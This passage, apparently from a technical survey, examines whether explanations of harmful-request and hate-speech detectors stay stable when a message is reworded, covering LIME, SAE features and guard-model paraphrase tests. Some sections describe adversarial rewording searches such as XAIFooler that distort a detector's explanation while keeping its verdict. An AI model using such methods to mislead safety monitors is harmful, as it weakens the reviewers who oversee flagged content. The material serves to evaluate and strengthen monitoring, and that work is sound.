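Because Jaccard overlap ignores order, Burger, Chen and Le use rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to agreement near the top. For two lists cut off at depth k,

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × (shared items in the top d) / d

where the sum runs from d = 1 to k and p is a number between 0 and 1. Take the lists A, B, C and A, C, B with p = 0.5:

| Depth | Shared items | Agreement | Weight | Product |
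|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 0.875 | 0.75 |

The two lists score 0.75, but two identical lists would score only 0.875, because the remaining weight of 0.125 belongs to ranks below the cutoff. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) describes the score as a lower bound, since agreement at those ranks could only raise it. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.75 / 0.875 = 0.86, which is easier to interpret. If A and B had swapped places instead, the score before division would have been 0.375, because the lists would disagree about the first item.

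A smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, describe the opposite effect, which doesn't fit the formula. With p = 0.9 and a cutoff at three, identical lists would score only 0.27, so an RBO score is hard to interpret without knowing p and the cutoff.

RBO also works when the lists have different lengths or share only some items, which is common after rewording. However, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that scores can differ substantially depending on how one handles items with equal weight. A measure of order alone also cannot detect a change in the size of the weights. In the study of tabular data, for example, rounding people's ages into a few groups greatly changed the SHAP values for 45–94% of cases without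 changing the predicted class, yet the three most important features stayed the same.

### Searching for a damaging rewording

Burger, Chen and Le tested how far rewording a text could change LIME's list without changing the text's meaning or the classifier's verdict. Their program, XAIFooler, skips very common words and the words at the top of LIME's list. It ranks the remaining words by how much removing each one changes the prediction. For each word in turn, it tries replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, runs LIME on the new text, and keeps the replacement that lowers RBO the most. The classifier must predict the same class, and the original top words must still appear somewhere in the explanation.

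In the paper's main text, the program may replace up to 10% of the words, or three words if that is more, while the appendix gives the limit as 20%. Under either limit, the program may replace about three words in an average tweet of 11 words.

In one example, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a description of symptoms moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in the word ranking. The predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

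The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three widely used language models, after training each on three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive, to choose among 21 diagnoses, and to detect gender bias in tweets. The F1 scores were between 0.89 and 0.97. The table shows how many of the top words stayed at the top, averaged over the three models:

| | New run on the same text | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
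|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, top 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptoms, top 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Tweets, top 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

The first column, a new run of LIME, is the baseline. On film reviews and symptom descriptions, random replacements changed the top words hardly more than a new run did, and even searched replacements removed only about 10 percentage points more of them. Searched replacements had a larger effect on the order of the top words. On film reviews, a measure of how many places these words moved was 5.5 for a new run, 6.7 for random replacements and 11.5 for searched ones.

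The search measures the worst case it can find, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary rewording would change the list. The search is the right test if someone might deliberately manipulate the explanation. The random replacements are more useful to a reviewer who wonders whether the writer's choice of words affected the highlight, although people don't choose their words at random either.

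The search may also select replacements that look damaging only because of LIME's own noise. Suppose 20 replacements have no real effect, and the similarity after each one varies around 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 20 similarities would typically be about 0.73, so a search that kept the replacement with the lowest similarity would appear to have found a damaging one. Running LIME several more times on the final text would show whether the damage was real.

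Some of the replacements are also poor paraphrases. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, roughly doubled on film reviews and tweets and more than tripled on symptom descriptions. Burger and Walter looked for the fewest replacements that would change an explanation. In one tweet, changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" was enough to move "tennis" from seventh place to first and cut RBO to 0.29. But "toy tennis" is not a natural phrase, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of normal rewording.

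Burger, Chen and Le also attacked the explanations of a hate-speech detector, using 300 posts. On average, 78% of the top two words stayed in the top two. In one post, the program replaced "think" with "thinking", which the post already contained, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first, above "liberals". LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so its weight for "thinking" now covered both occurrences, which could account for much of the change. The experiment shows only that LIME's list changed. The detector's reasons may have stayed the same, although the researchers say that such attacks can make a system give correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

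### Synonyms that count as different words

If "toxic" replaces "poisonous" in the text and has the same rank in the new list of highlighted words, Jaccard overlap and RBO both count this as one word removed and another added.

How similar two explanations appear can depend greatly on the measure used. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's message in which "vomit" became "puked" and "lot" became "lots". The similarity between the same two explanations was 0.10 by a version of Kendall's tau that counts the places where the lists differ, 0.72 by Jaccard overlap, 0.75 by RBO with p = 0.5, and 0.90 by a version of Jaccard that uses LIME's weights.

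They then repeated the search for damaging replacements with different similarity measures, counting a search as successful if the similarity fell to a chosen threshold. On tweets, with a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded 88% of the time by Jaccard overlap but only 40% by RBO with p = 0.5. The choice of measure alone could therefore make LIME look very fragile or fairly stable.

Their remedy is to match each replaced word with its original and give partial credit for similar meaning. The Jaccard version is

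J_W = Σ Syn(a, M(a)) / (number of different words in the two lists)

where M(a) is the word matched with a, and Syn is 1 for identical words and lower for less similar ones. With this correction, the Jaccard success rate on tweets fell from 88% to zero, while the RBO rate stayed at 40%. Most of what Jaccard had counted as instability was apparently just the replacement of words by their synonyms. RBO gives most of its weight to the first few ranks, so the changes it detected were mainly changes of order near the top.

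The correction still penalizes synonyms. Suppose two lists of five words share four, and the fifth is "poisonous" in one and "toxic" in the other. Ordinary Jaccard overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Even if Syn treats the two words as perfect synonyms, the corrected score is only 5/6, because the denominator still counts both. Renaming "toxic" as "poisonous" before comparing the lists would be simpler and would give 1. The correction may also hide some real changes, because the researchers calculate Syn from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. They acknowledge that even "good" and "frog" are likely to get some credit.

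Matching highlighted words between the original and reworded text is easy when each replacement changes one word in place, but much harder when "how much would it take" becomes "what dose would do it". A person or a language model then has to match whole phrases, and the similarity score depends on those judgments.

### When the highlight ought to change

Researchers were studying stability before they applied it to reworded text. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared the explanations of nearby inputs and took the largest value of

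(distance between the explanations) / (distance between the inputs)

as a measure of instability. This is also a worst-case measure. In one example, they changed a photograph of a dog so slightly that most people would not notice. The classifier's probability for the right breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the highlighted pixels were remarkably different.

They then asked whether an explanation should be stable if the model is not, and answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to trace a particular output back to the input should see everything that influenced it, including irrelevant details, while someone who wants to learn about the subject the model was trained on should see only what the model uses consistently. A person reviewing a flag usually wants to trace the output, so a highlight that changes with the wording may be what they need.

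The detector mentioned earlier that reacts more strongly to "poisonous" than to "toxic" is a case of this. Here are some invented scores for the message about the neighbour's dog:

| | With "poisonous" | With "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Without that word | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Without "how much" | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The second row is the same in both columns because the remaining text is identical. Removing "poisonous" lowers the score by 0.51, and removing "toxic" lowers it by 0.20. Removing "how much" lowers it by 0.30 in both versions. A faithful highlight should therefore rank "poisonous" first in the original message and "how much" first in the reworded one. A method that ranked the poison word first in both would be more stable but wrong about the reworded message.

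With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both versions, so checking only that the verdict is unchanged would miss the difference. Burger, Chen and Le require only that the predicted class stay the same, which allows large changes in the score. Some of the instability they attribute to LIME may therefore come from the classifiers, and they list the classifier's influence as an open question. Even when the score is unchanged, the reasons for it may differ, because one word's effect can grow while another's shrinks.

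In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation of this kind should be judged by its faithfulness. By that standard, a changed highlight counts against the method only if the words' effects on the score stayed the same. If removing "toxic" had lowered the score by 0.51 too and LIME had still put "how much" first, LIME would have been at fault.

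Counting how often rewording changes the verdict is also useful. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives two simple measures for language models: how often the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across its paraphrases, and how often a set of paraphrases gets at least two different answers. If a detector does badly on these, its operator should probably improve the detector before working on the highlights.

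### Tests with ordinary rewording

There is less evidence about rewordings that were not chosen to do damage. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measured the overlap between a prompt's important words before and after a small change that should not matter. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.62 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. These numbers are hard to rely on because they come from ten prompts and models that are now old. To interpret them, one would also need the overlap between two runs on an unchanged prompt.

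In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample. They gave each word in film reviews a 20% chance of being replaced by a dictionary synonym and calculated SHAP values for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Their stability score fell by 10–14% for BERT and RoBERTa. On one test set, BERT's score fell from 0.110 to 0.095.

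The score is the average similarity between the explanations of different reviews with the same label. The researchers calculate it once for the original reviews and once for the reworded ones, but never compare a review with its own rewording, so it doesn't directly measure stability under rewording. The low scores are unsurprising, since two positive reviews may praise entirely different things. The fall shows that the explanations of reworded reviews resembled one another slightly less, but a reviewer can't conclude from it that 10–14% of a highlight would change.

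Another test keeps much of the wording but changes the intent, so a good highlight should disappear. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built such pairs of harmful and harmless conversations. They trained a model, MTAG-Probe, to find the evidence in long conversations where a chatbot ends up helping with something harmful, marking both the messages and the words within them. To create the training labels, they replaced a user's message or phrase with a neutral alternative and ran the conversation again. If the chatbot's behaviour became much safer, they counted the original text as evidence.

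MTAG-Probe's F1 was 91.5 for finding the right spans but only 63.6 for finding the right messages. The lower score matters for a reviewer who has to decide where to start reading in a long conversation. MTAG-Probe's false-attribution rate was 28.7%, compared with 94.7% for a language model used as a safety judge.

Repeating these measurements on reworded conversations would not be enough to show that the highlights are stable, because F1 measures only agreement with a reference. If the reference contains four words, a highlighter could mark two of them before the rewording and the other two afterwards, with the same F1 both times. MTAG-Probe is also separate from the safety detectors whose flags it might accompany, such as Llama Guard. Removing MTAG-Probe's top-ranked evidence, up to 15% of the user's words, changed 50.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts, compared with 17.7% for random removals.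 Its highlights are therefore relevant to many of Llama Guard's flags, but a change in them after rewording could come from MTAG-Probe, even if what triggered Llama Guard's flag stayed the same.

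## Sparse-autoencoder features when the text is reworded

Two runs of LIME on the same message can produce different lists. Encoding a text into SAE features involves no random sampling, so the same text always gives the same activations. If a feature disappears from the list after a rewording, the new wording must be responsible. It is harder to tell whether the rewording removed what the feature responds to or the feature failed to stay active when it should have.

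Researchers study how features respond to rewording through feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on one text is also active on another with the same relevant meaning. Even fairly sensitive features can produce an unstable list. If a reviewer's list has five features, each with a sensitivity of 0.9, and they drop out independently, all five will stay active after only about 59% of rewordings. Sensitivity also doesn't measure the size of the activation, so a feature can still count as active when most of its contribution has disappeared.

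### New texts for an old feature

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) starts from 15 short snippets on which a feature is active, with the activating tokens marked. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten new texts that share whatever the snippets have in common, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten on which it activates. The researchers leave the feature's label out of the prompt because, if the feature stayed inactive on texts written from a label, either the feature or the label could be at fault. When they tried adding labels, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because the labels were too general.

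The new texts are not paraphrases. In the researchers' illustration, texts for a watermelon feature range from the retail price of one variety to a craving during pregnancy. This is a broader test than rewording a single message, so a feature that fails it might still stay active on an ordinary paraphrase of a text that strongly activates it.

The main experiment sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, of which 2,061 met the conditions for testing. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was 0.24, so a high label score is weak evidence that a feature will activate whenever its label applies.

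With only ten texts per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 features are probably more sensitive than their scores. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23. In some generated texts, the word that was supposed to activate the feature also came almost at the start, which left the language model little context. The researchers think this may explain three of the eight well-labelled features that never activated.

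Some generated texts may have failed to activate the feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad examples. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, people judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the real examples and only one to be seemingly unrelated. For the 24 real examples included as a comparison, the figure was 83% indistinguishable. This comparison group was small, and at least one of the researchers helped with the judging, but the result is still good evidence that bad examples did not cause the failures.

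A feature might respond reliably to a narrower pattern than its label describes, one that depends on a detail people don't notice. A reviewer, who reads only the label, would still expect the feature to be active wherever the label fits. Absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, would cause the same problem.

The researchers tested only features that met two conditions. Each feature needed at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text, and it had to stay active on at least 90% of its examples when these were cut to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Without the second condition, a feature could fail because the short text lacked the context it needs. But the two conditions excluded 51% of the sampled features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. The excluded features may include many that a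 detector needs. In the message about the neighbour's dog, for example, a feature for wanting to harm an animal would have to combine the complaint in the first sentence with the question in the second.

Among the features that passed, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in seven types of smaller SAE, and the decline persisted when the researchers reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of frequent and infrequent ones. A wider SAE can explain a flag with more specific features, but each feature seems less likely to activate every time it should.

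### The cutoff in a TopK SAE

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested features on actual paraphrases. They had GPT-4o reword short passages, and people checked that the meaning had stayed the same. They then measured how often a feature active on the original was still active on the paraphrase. Most of their experiments used TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2.

A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a rewording can remove a feature from that set by raising another feature's score. The invented scores below are for the message about the neighbour's dog, with k = 3.

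| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| "Poisoning" | 6.10 | 5.70 |
| "Asking for an amount" | 4.70 | 4.90 |
| "Food ingredients" | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| "Complaints about a neighbour" | 1.28 | 1.31 |

A selected feature's margin is its score minus the highest score that missed the cutoff. On the original message, "poisoning" has a margin of 4.82 and "food ingredients" has a margin of 0.02. The rewording lowers the score for "poisoning" by 0.40, but the feature stays selected. The score for "food ingredients" falls by 0.01, while "complaints about a neighbour" gains 0.03 and replaces it. The activation of "food ingredients" then drops from 1.30 to zero. If a detector gave that feature a weight of 2, these tiny score changes would remove a contribution of 2.6.

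In one case, GPT-4o reworded "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". The SAE selects the top 128 features (k = 128). One feature ranked 128th on the original sentence, with a margin of 0.022, but 155th on the paraphrase, so the SAE no longer selected it.

This shows how a feature loses its place, but the feature may not have been active in the first place. After choosing the top 128, the SAE sets any negative score to zero, and with a k this large, the last few places often go to features with negative scores. Huang and colleagues say that many features in their set of examples scored zero or less even on the original text. Those features were never active, so a reviewer would not have seen them on the list.

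The margin is still a useful predictor of which features paraphrasing removes from the top 128. When the researchers divided the selected features into eight equal groups by margin, paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the group closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of the group farthest from it. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they apparently include features that the SAE selected but then set to zero. The researchers also report an AUROC of 0.728 for predicting these removals from the margin. The eight groups alone would imply about 0.90, and the lower figure may be a better guide to features that were actually active. At six other depths in GPT-2, the AUROC was between 0.747 and 0.850.

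A drop rate of 94% is higher than random changes alone would produce. Huang and colleagues approximate the probability that a feature drops out as

P(drop) = Φ((−m − μ) / σ)

where m is the feature's margin on the original text, μ is the average change in the margin after paraphrasing, σ is the spread of those changes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If paraphrases raised and lowered margins equally often, μ would be zero and even a feature right at the cutoff would drop out only half the time. The measured rate implies that μ is negative. That makes sense, because a feature that barely made the top 128 probably did so partly because the original wording happened to favour it. Almost any other wording will favour it less.

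The group with the largest margins had an average rank of 10 on the original text, so the most strongly active features nearly always kept their places. This is reassuring for a list of five reasons, except that a weakly active feature with a large weight could top the reviewer's list and still be close to the cutoff.

JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own threshold, show a similar pattern. On a published Gemma Scope SAE, paraphrasing switched off about 24% of active features overall. It switched off 61.8% of the tenth closest to their thresholds and 1.5% of the tenth farthest away.

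### More active features or a wider dictionary

Developers often increase a TopK SAE's width and its k together. To separate the effects of the two, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, with three random seeds per combination. The table gives the average sensitivity of what they call rare features.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
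| k of 32, 64 or 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width of 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k reduced sensitivity by almost 15 percentage points, while changing the width had little effect. The researchers attribute the drop to a larger k putting the cutoff where scores are crowded together. As k rose, the share of texts on which the last selected feature and the first rejected one scored within 0.01 of each other grew from 10% to 54%. Reconstruction error fell over the same range, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would pick the setting with the least sensitive features.

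Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Increasing width reduced sensitivity, and SAEs with more features active at once were slightly more sensitive. The difference between TopK and JumpReLU may explain part of this, since their largest SAEs were JumpReLU SAEs, where a feature can be active regardless of how strongly others activate. But their smaller SAEs, which included TopK ones, also tended to be more sensitive when more features were active, although those results were noisy.

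The widest GPT-2 SAE is also less than a fifth as wide as the narrowest one in the Gemma Scope comparison. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on Gemma 2 9B with k fixed at 64, and sensitivity fell from 0.672 at 16,384 features to 0.647 at 65,536. The drop is small, but it is in the direction Tian and colleagues would predict.

"Rare" is also misleading here, because it refers to features active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, which would be at least 10,000 times in 2 million tokens. Tian and colleagues required only 15 examples in the same amount of text. In the widest GPT-2 SAE, about three quarters of the features that were ever active fell below the 0.5% limit, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the averages. If widening an SAE mainly adds features below this limit, their experiment would miss most of the effect of width.

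The same limits complicate the result for k. At a fixed width, raising k from 32 to 128 lets up to four times as many features be active at once, so a feature that was active on 0.2% of activations may now be active on 0.8% and enter the "rare" group. The groups compared at the two values of k therefore contain different features, which could explain some of the fall in sensitivity.

For GPT-2 SAEs with 12,288 features and k = 128, the paper gives a rare-feature sensitivity of 0.585 in its main comparison but 0.454 in an appendix. Both figures are averages over five seeds and were supposedly measured in the same way. The difference is unexplained and nearly as large as the whole effect of k. Comparisons within one set of results are probably safe, but none of these values should be treated as the sensitivity of TopK features in general. An operator choosing an SAE for a detector should measure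 sensitivity on the kind of text the detector handles rather than rely on a rule about width or k from either paper.

### Training features to keep their places

If features drop out because rivals overtake them, training could penalise the SAE whenever this happens. Huang and colleagues add the following term to the usual reconstruction loss:

L_rank = λ · average over i of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′)))

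The average is over the features that were active on the original text x. The score of feature i on the paraphrase x′ is a_i(x′), and B(x′) summarises the scores of the R features just below the cutoff on the paraphrase:

B(x′) = log( (1/R) · Σ exp(a_j(x′)) )

This is close to an ordinary average but gives more weight to the strongest rivals. The constant γ, set at 0.01, is the lead a feature should have over its rivals, and λ sets the penalty's weight. If a feature scores 1.20 on the paraphrase and B is 1.25, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.01 − (1.20 − 1.25) = 0.06. Training can reduce it by raising the feature's score or lowering its rivals' scores. Once the feature leads by 0.01, the penalty is zero.

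The researchers compared this ranking loss with several alternatives, including one that rewards the SAE for activating the same features on both texts and one that widens the gap at the cutoff on every text.

| Training method | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Features ever active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Same active features on both texts | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
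| Wider gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Ranking loss | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Widening the gap did serious damage. The ranking loss left as many features near the cutoff as before but kept more of the original features above it. The researchers used these texts to choose λ and R, which may have inflated the gain, so they ran a second test on 856 new texts with two paraphrases each. Sensitivity there rose from 0.467 to 0.555, although the rare features still dropped out on more than four paraphrases in ten.

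Huang and colleagues also measured how often a rare feature that was active on one text was active on a paraphrase of a different text. With the ranking loss, this share rose from 0.452 to 0.507, while the share of features retained on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. Most of the improvement in retention may therefore come from features becoming active on more texts of every kind. They state that false positives on unrelated text stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

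The method didn't transfer well to other models either. It raised sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it from 0.647 to 0.639 in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers point out that Gemma's cutoff was much less crowded, with 18.6% of texts having a gap below 0.01, so the ranking loss had less to fix. But crowding can't be the whole explanation for why features drop out, because over a third of Gemma's rare features still did. Qwen had the most crowded cutoff of the three models, at 74.4%, and by far the highest sensitivity. This comparison is rough, since a gap of 0.01 can mean different things in models with different ranges of scores.

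### The trouble with averaged activations

Huang and colleagues get one set of features per text by averaging the language model's activations over all the tokens and then running the SAE on the average. This is another limitation of these experiments that matters for detectors. Max pooling instead runs the SAE on each token first, then takes each feature's highest value across the tokens.

Whether the encoder runs before or after pooling makes a large difference. Suppose a feature's raw score is 6 on "poisonous" and −0.5 on each of the other 19 tokens in a message. Encoding each token and taking the maximum gives the feature a value of 6. If the activations are averaged first, the feature's raw score is the average of its token scores, (6 − 9.5) / 20, or about −0.18, so the feature is inactive. A feature that is slightly positive on every token would stay active after averaging, even though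 it never responds strongly. Averaging first therefore favours vague, widespread features over the brief, specific ones that explain a flag well.

The part of the SAE's training that teaches it to reconstruct activations also included no such averages, and the check with the wrong paraphrases suggests that its response to them is unusual. "Rare" features are defined as those active on at most 5% of activations, so they should rarely be active on an unrelated text. Yet 45% of the rare features active on one text were also active on a paraphrase of another. The frequencies were measured on single tokens and evidently don't carry over to averages.

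A max-pooled detector should lose features less often, because a feature stays active if any token in the paraphrase activates it. But the feature's value depends on a single token, so its contribution could still change a lot when someone replaces that word.

### Replacing one word with a synonym

A much smaller change is enough to alter the set of active features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They compared the most active features before and after the change.

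| Language model and SAE width | Most active features in common |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 66.2% |

Each percentage is the share of one list that also appears in another list of the same length. A 70% share is equivalent to a Jaccard overlap of 0.54. In both Gemma models, the lists from the wider SAE overlapped slightly less, which is again consistent with what Tian and colleagues reported about width.

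The researchers also followed five individual features per text, and a synonym never switched any of them on or off in any of the five SAEs. This is consistent with the table because they had chosen the features with the highest or lowest activations. The most active features are usually far from the cutoff, and some of the least active may be features that no text activates. The features that changed in the table were presumably in between. Li and colleagues conclude that the features of a text as a group are not robust even to ordinary synonyms, but the result for the strongest features may matter more to a reviewer with a short list of features.

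Two details of the method probably increased the turnover. The texts were short, mostly 5 to 30 tokens, so one word was a substantial part of each. The researchers also added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text and read the features at that point, where the model is about to predict a topic. A synonym might change which word the model predicts next without changing much of what it represents about the sentence. Replacement words chosen deliberately to disturb the features can change far more of them than an average synonym does.

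### Stable across a dataset, unstable on one text

A feature can be a reliable sign of some property across a dataset and still be missing from many individual texts. The selection method used by Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, shows why. They look for features related to personality traits, using pairs of descriptions that differ only in the trait, such as an extraverted and an introverted reaction to the same situation. After max pooling, they calculate for each feature

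Δ = | share of positive texts on which it is active − share of negative texts on which it is active |

and keep the features with a large enough difference that are also active often enough on at least one side.

Suppose a feature is active on 80% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones, a difference of 0.70. After every text is reworded, a quarter of the texts that had the feature lose it, and one in twenty of the others gain it. The shares become 61% and 12%, and the difference falls to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.3, the method would select the feature both times, and a researcher could fairly describe the selection as stable. But a quarter of the people whose flags depended on that feature would get a different explanation after the rewording. If the gains and losses in each group were equal, the shares and their difference would not change at all, even though individual explanations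 would.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the selection of SAE features is robust to noise in the data because the features are sparse. This is plausible when the selection is based on many texts, since errors on individual texts partly average out, but that robustness is not evidence about a single flag. Their results also suggest a problem for highlighting, because some of the selected features were active on commas, full stops and conjunctions as well as on relevant words. A paraphrase that merges two sentences would remove the full stop, so the highlight would have to move even if the feature stayed active.

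*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* makes six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and compares the active features in 27 SAEs. It measures both single prompts and general patterns.

| Change | Example | Jaccard overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Competing task added | A note to ignore, about bicycles | 0.36 |
| Format label added | "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | A closed office window | 0.38 |
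| Instruction about the answer added | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Punctuation inserted | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Words swapped | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 0.78 |

None of these is a true paraphrase, because the first four add text and the last can change what the prompt says. They are still informative because the researchers always compared features at the same token, the final token of a phrase that every version kept. Adding a format label switched off an average of 48% of the features active at that unchanged token. The added text must have affected those features through attention. An operator who puts flagged messages into a new template before rerunning the detector could therefore change the features considerably without changing the messages.

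The harmful-request detectors from this paper, which use SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, were much more stable than these overlaps might suggest. Their AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, and between 4.2% and 9.5% of their decisions changed. The detectors give most features a weight of zero, so most of the turnover in active features doesn't affect the score. This is a good reason to compare features' contributions to the score when testing an explanation, since the overlap of all active features would make the reasons look much less stable than they are.

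The features that mattered changed in fairly predictable ways. For each prompt and each kind of change, the researchers used five altered versions to pick up to 20 features whose values changed a lot and in a consistent direction. In ten other versions of the same kind, these features moved in the expected direction about 87% of the time in both detectors, compared with 82% and 79% for features picked only for the size of their change. Restoring the picked features to their original values corrected about 72% of the detectors' errors on the altered prompts. Choosing the features with the largest weights instead would have missed much of the change in score.

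## Testing the explanation of one flag from start to finish

Suppose a harmful-request detector flags the message "The dog next door barks all night. Which foods are poisonous to dogs, and how much would it take?" The operator wants to know whether the reasons shown to the reviewer depend on the sender's wording. The numbers for this message are invented to illustrate the method.

The detector is a logistic regression on max-pooled SAE features, with a threshold of 0.5. The operator keeps the detector, the threshold, the SAE and any template around the message fixed, because changing any of them could alter the list of features even when the message isn't reworded. The operator also decides in advance how similar two sets of reasons must be to count as the same, because otherwise it would be easy to pick whichever rule makes the explanation look good.

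### Writing and checking the paraphrases

A language model writes 20 paraphrases. Five change the vocabulary, five the sentence structure, five the register (more formal or more casual) and five the length. The model doesn't see the detector's scores, because seeing them could turn the test into a search for the worst case.

It is hard to reword the message without changing its meaning, because harm to the dog is only implied by a complaint placed next to a question about poison. Removing the complaint leaves an innocent question, while rewording the message as "How much chocolate would kill next door's dog?" makes the implication explicit. Either version changes the meaning, so the score could move for good reason.

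In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran a large test of this kind on six guard models, or safety filters, by having them score a chatbot's replies. In their opening example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41. They treat the two as equivalent, but only the second implies that the request was unsafe.

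The researchers used the same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write their automatic paraphrases and to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, 64% of the pairs the model accepted were equivalent by the researchers' standard, and it accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs. When they counted only its most confident answers, 92% of the accepted pairs were equivalent, but it accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

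The 64% is low partly because only 338 of the benchmark's 1,379 pairs counted as equivalent. The judge wrongly accepted about 10% of the others. If 90% of a paraphraser's output were good, the same error rates would make 98% of the accepted texts good. But bad paraphrases tend to be near misses, which are harder to catch than unrelated sentences. The benchmark's standard for equivalence was also lenient. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) examined 338 highly similar pairs from the same benchmark, apparently the same ones, and accepted only 109 as true paraphrases. Their two annotators initially disagreed on 56 pairs.

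The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 9% of a set of guaranteed paraphrases when Michail and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were "paraphrases", and 35% when they asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent". That model is old, but an operator should still try the prompt on examples with known answers.

The judge should come from a different developer than the paraphraser, because models from the same developer make more of the same mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Even so, in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two judges with the most similar errors came from different model families. Adding judges also provides less information than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much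 information as two independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5.

People therefore have to check some of the paraphrases. For a single flag, one person can read all 20. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people directly, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserve the meaning, and requiring an average score of at least 4. For this message the question should mention intent, as it did in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), where at least three people checked each of 500 pairs. People won't always agree, and *Say It Another Way* (2025) describes judgments about synonyms as especially subjective.

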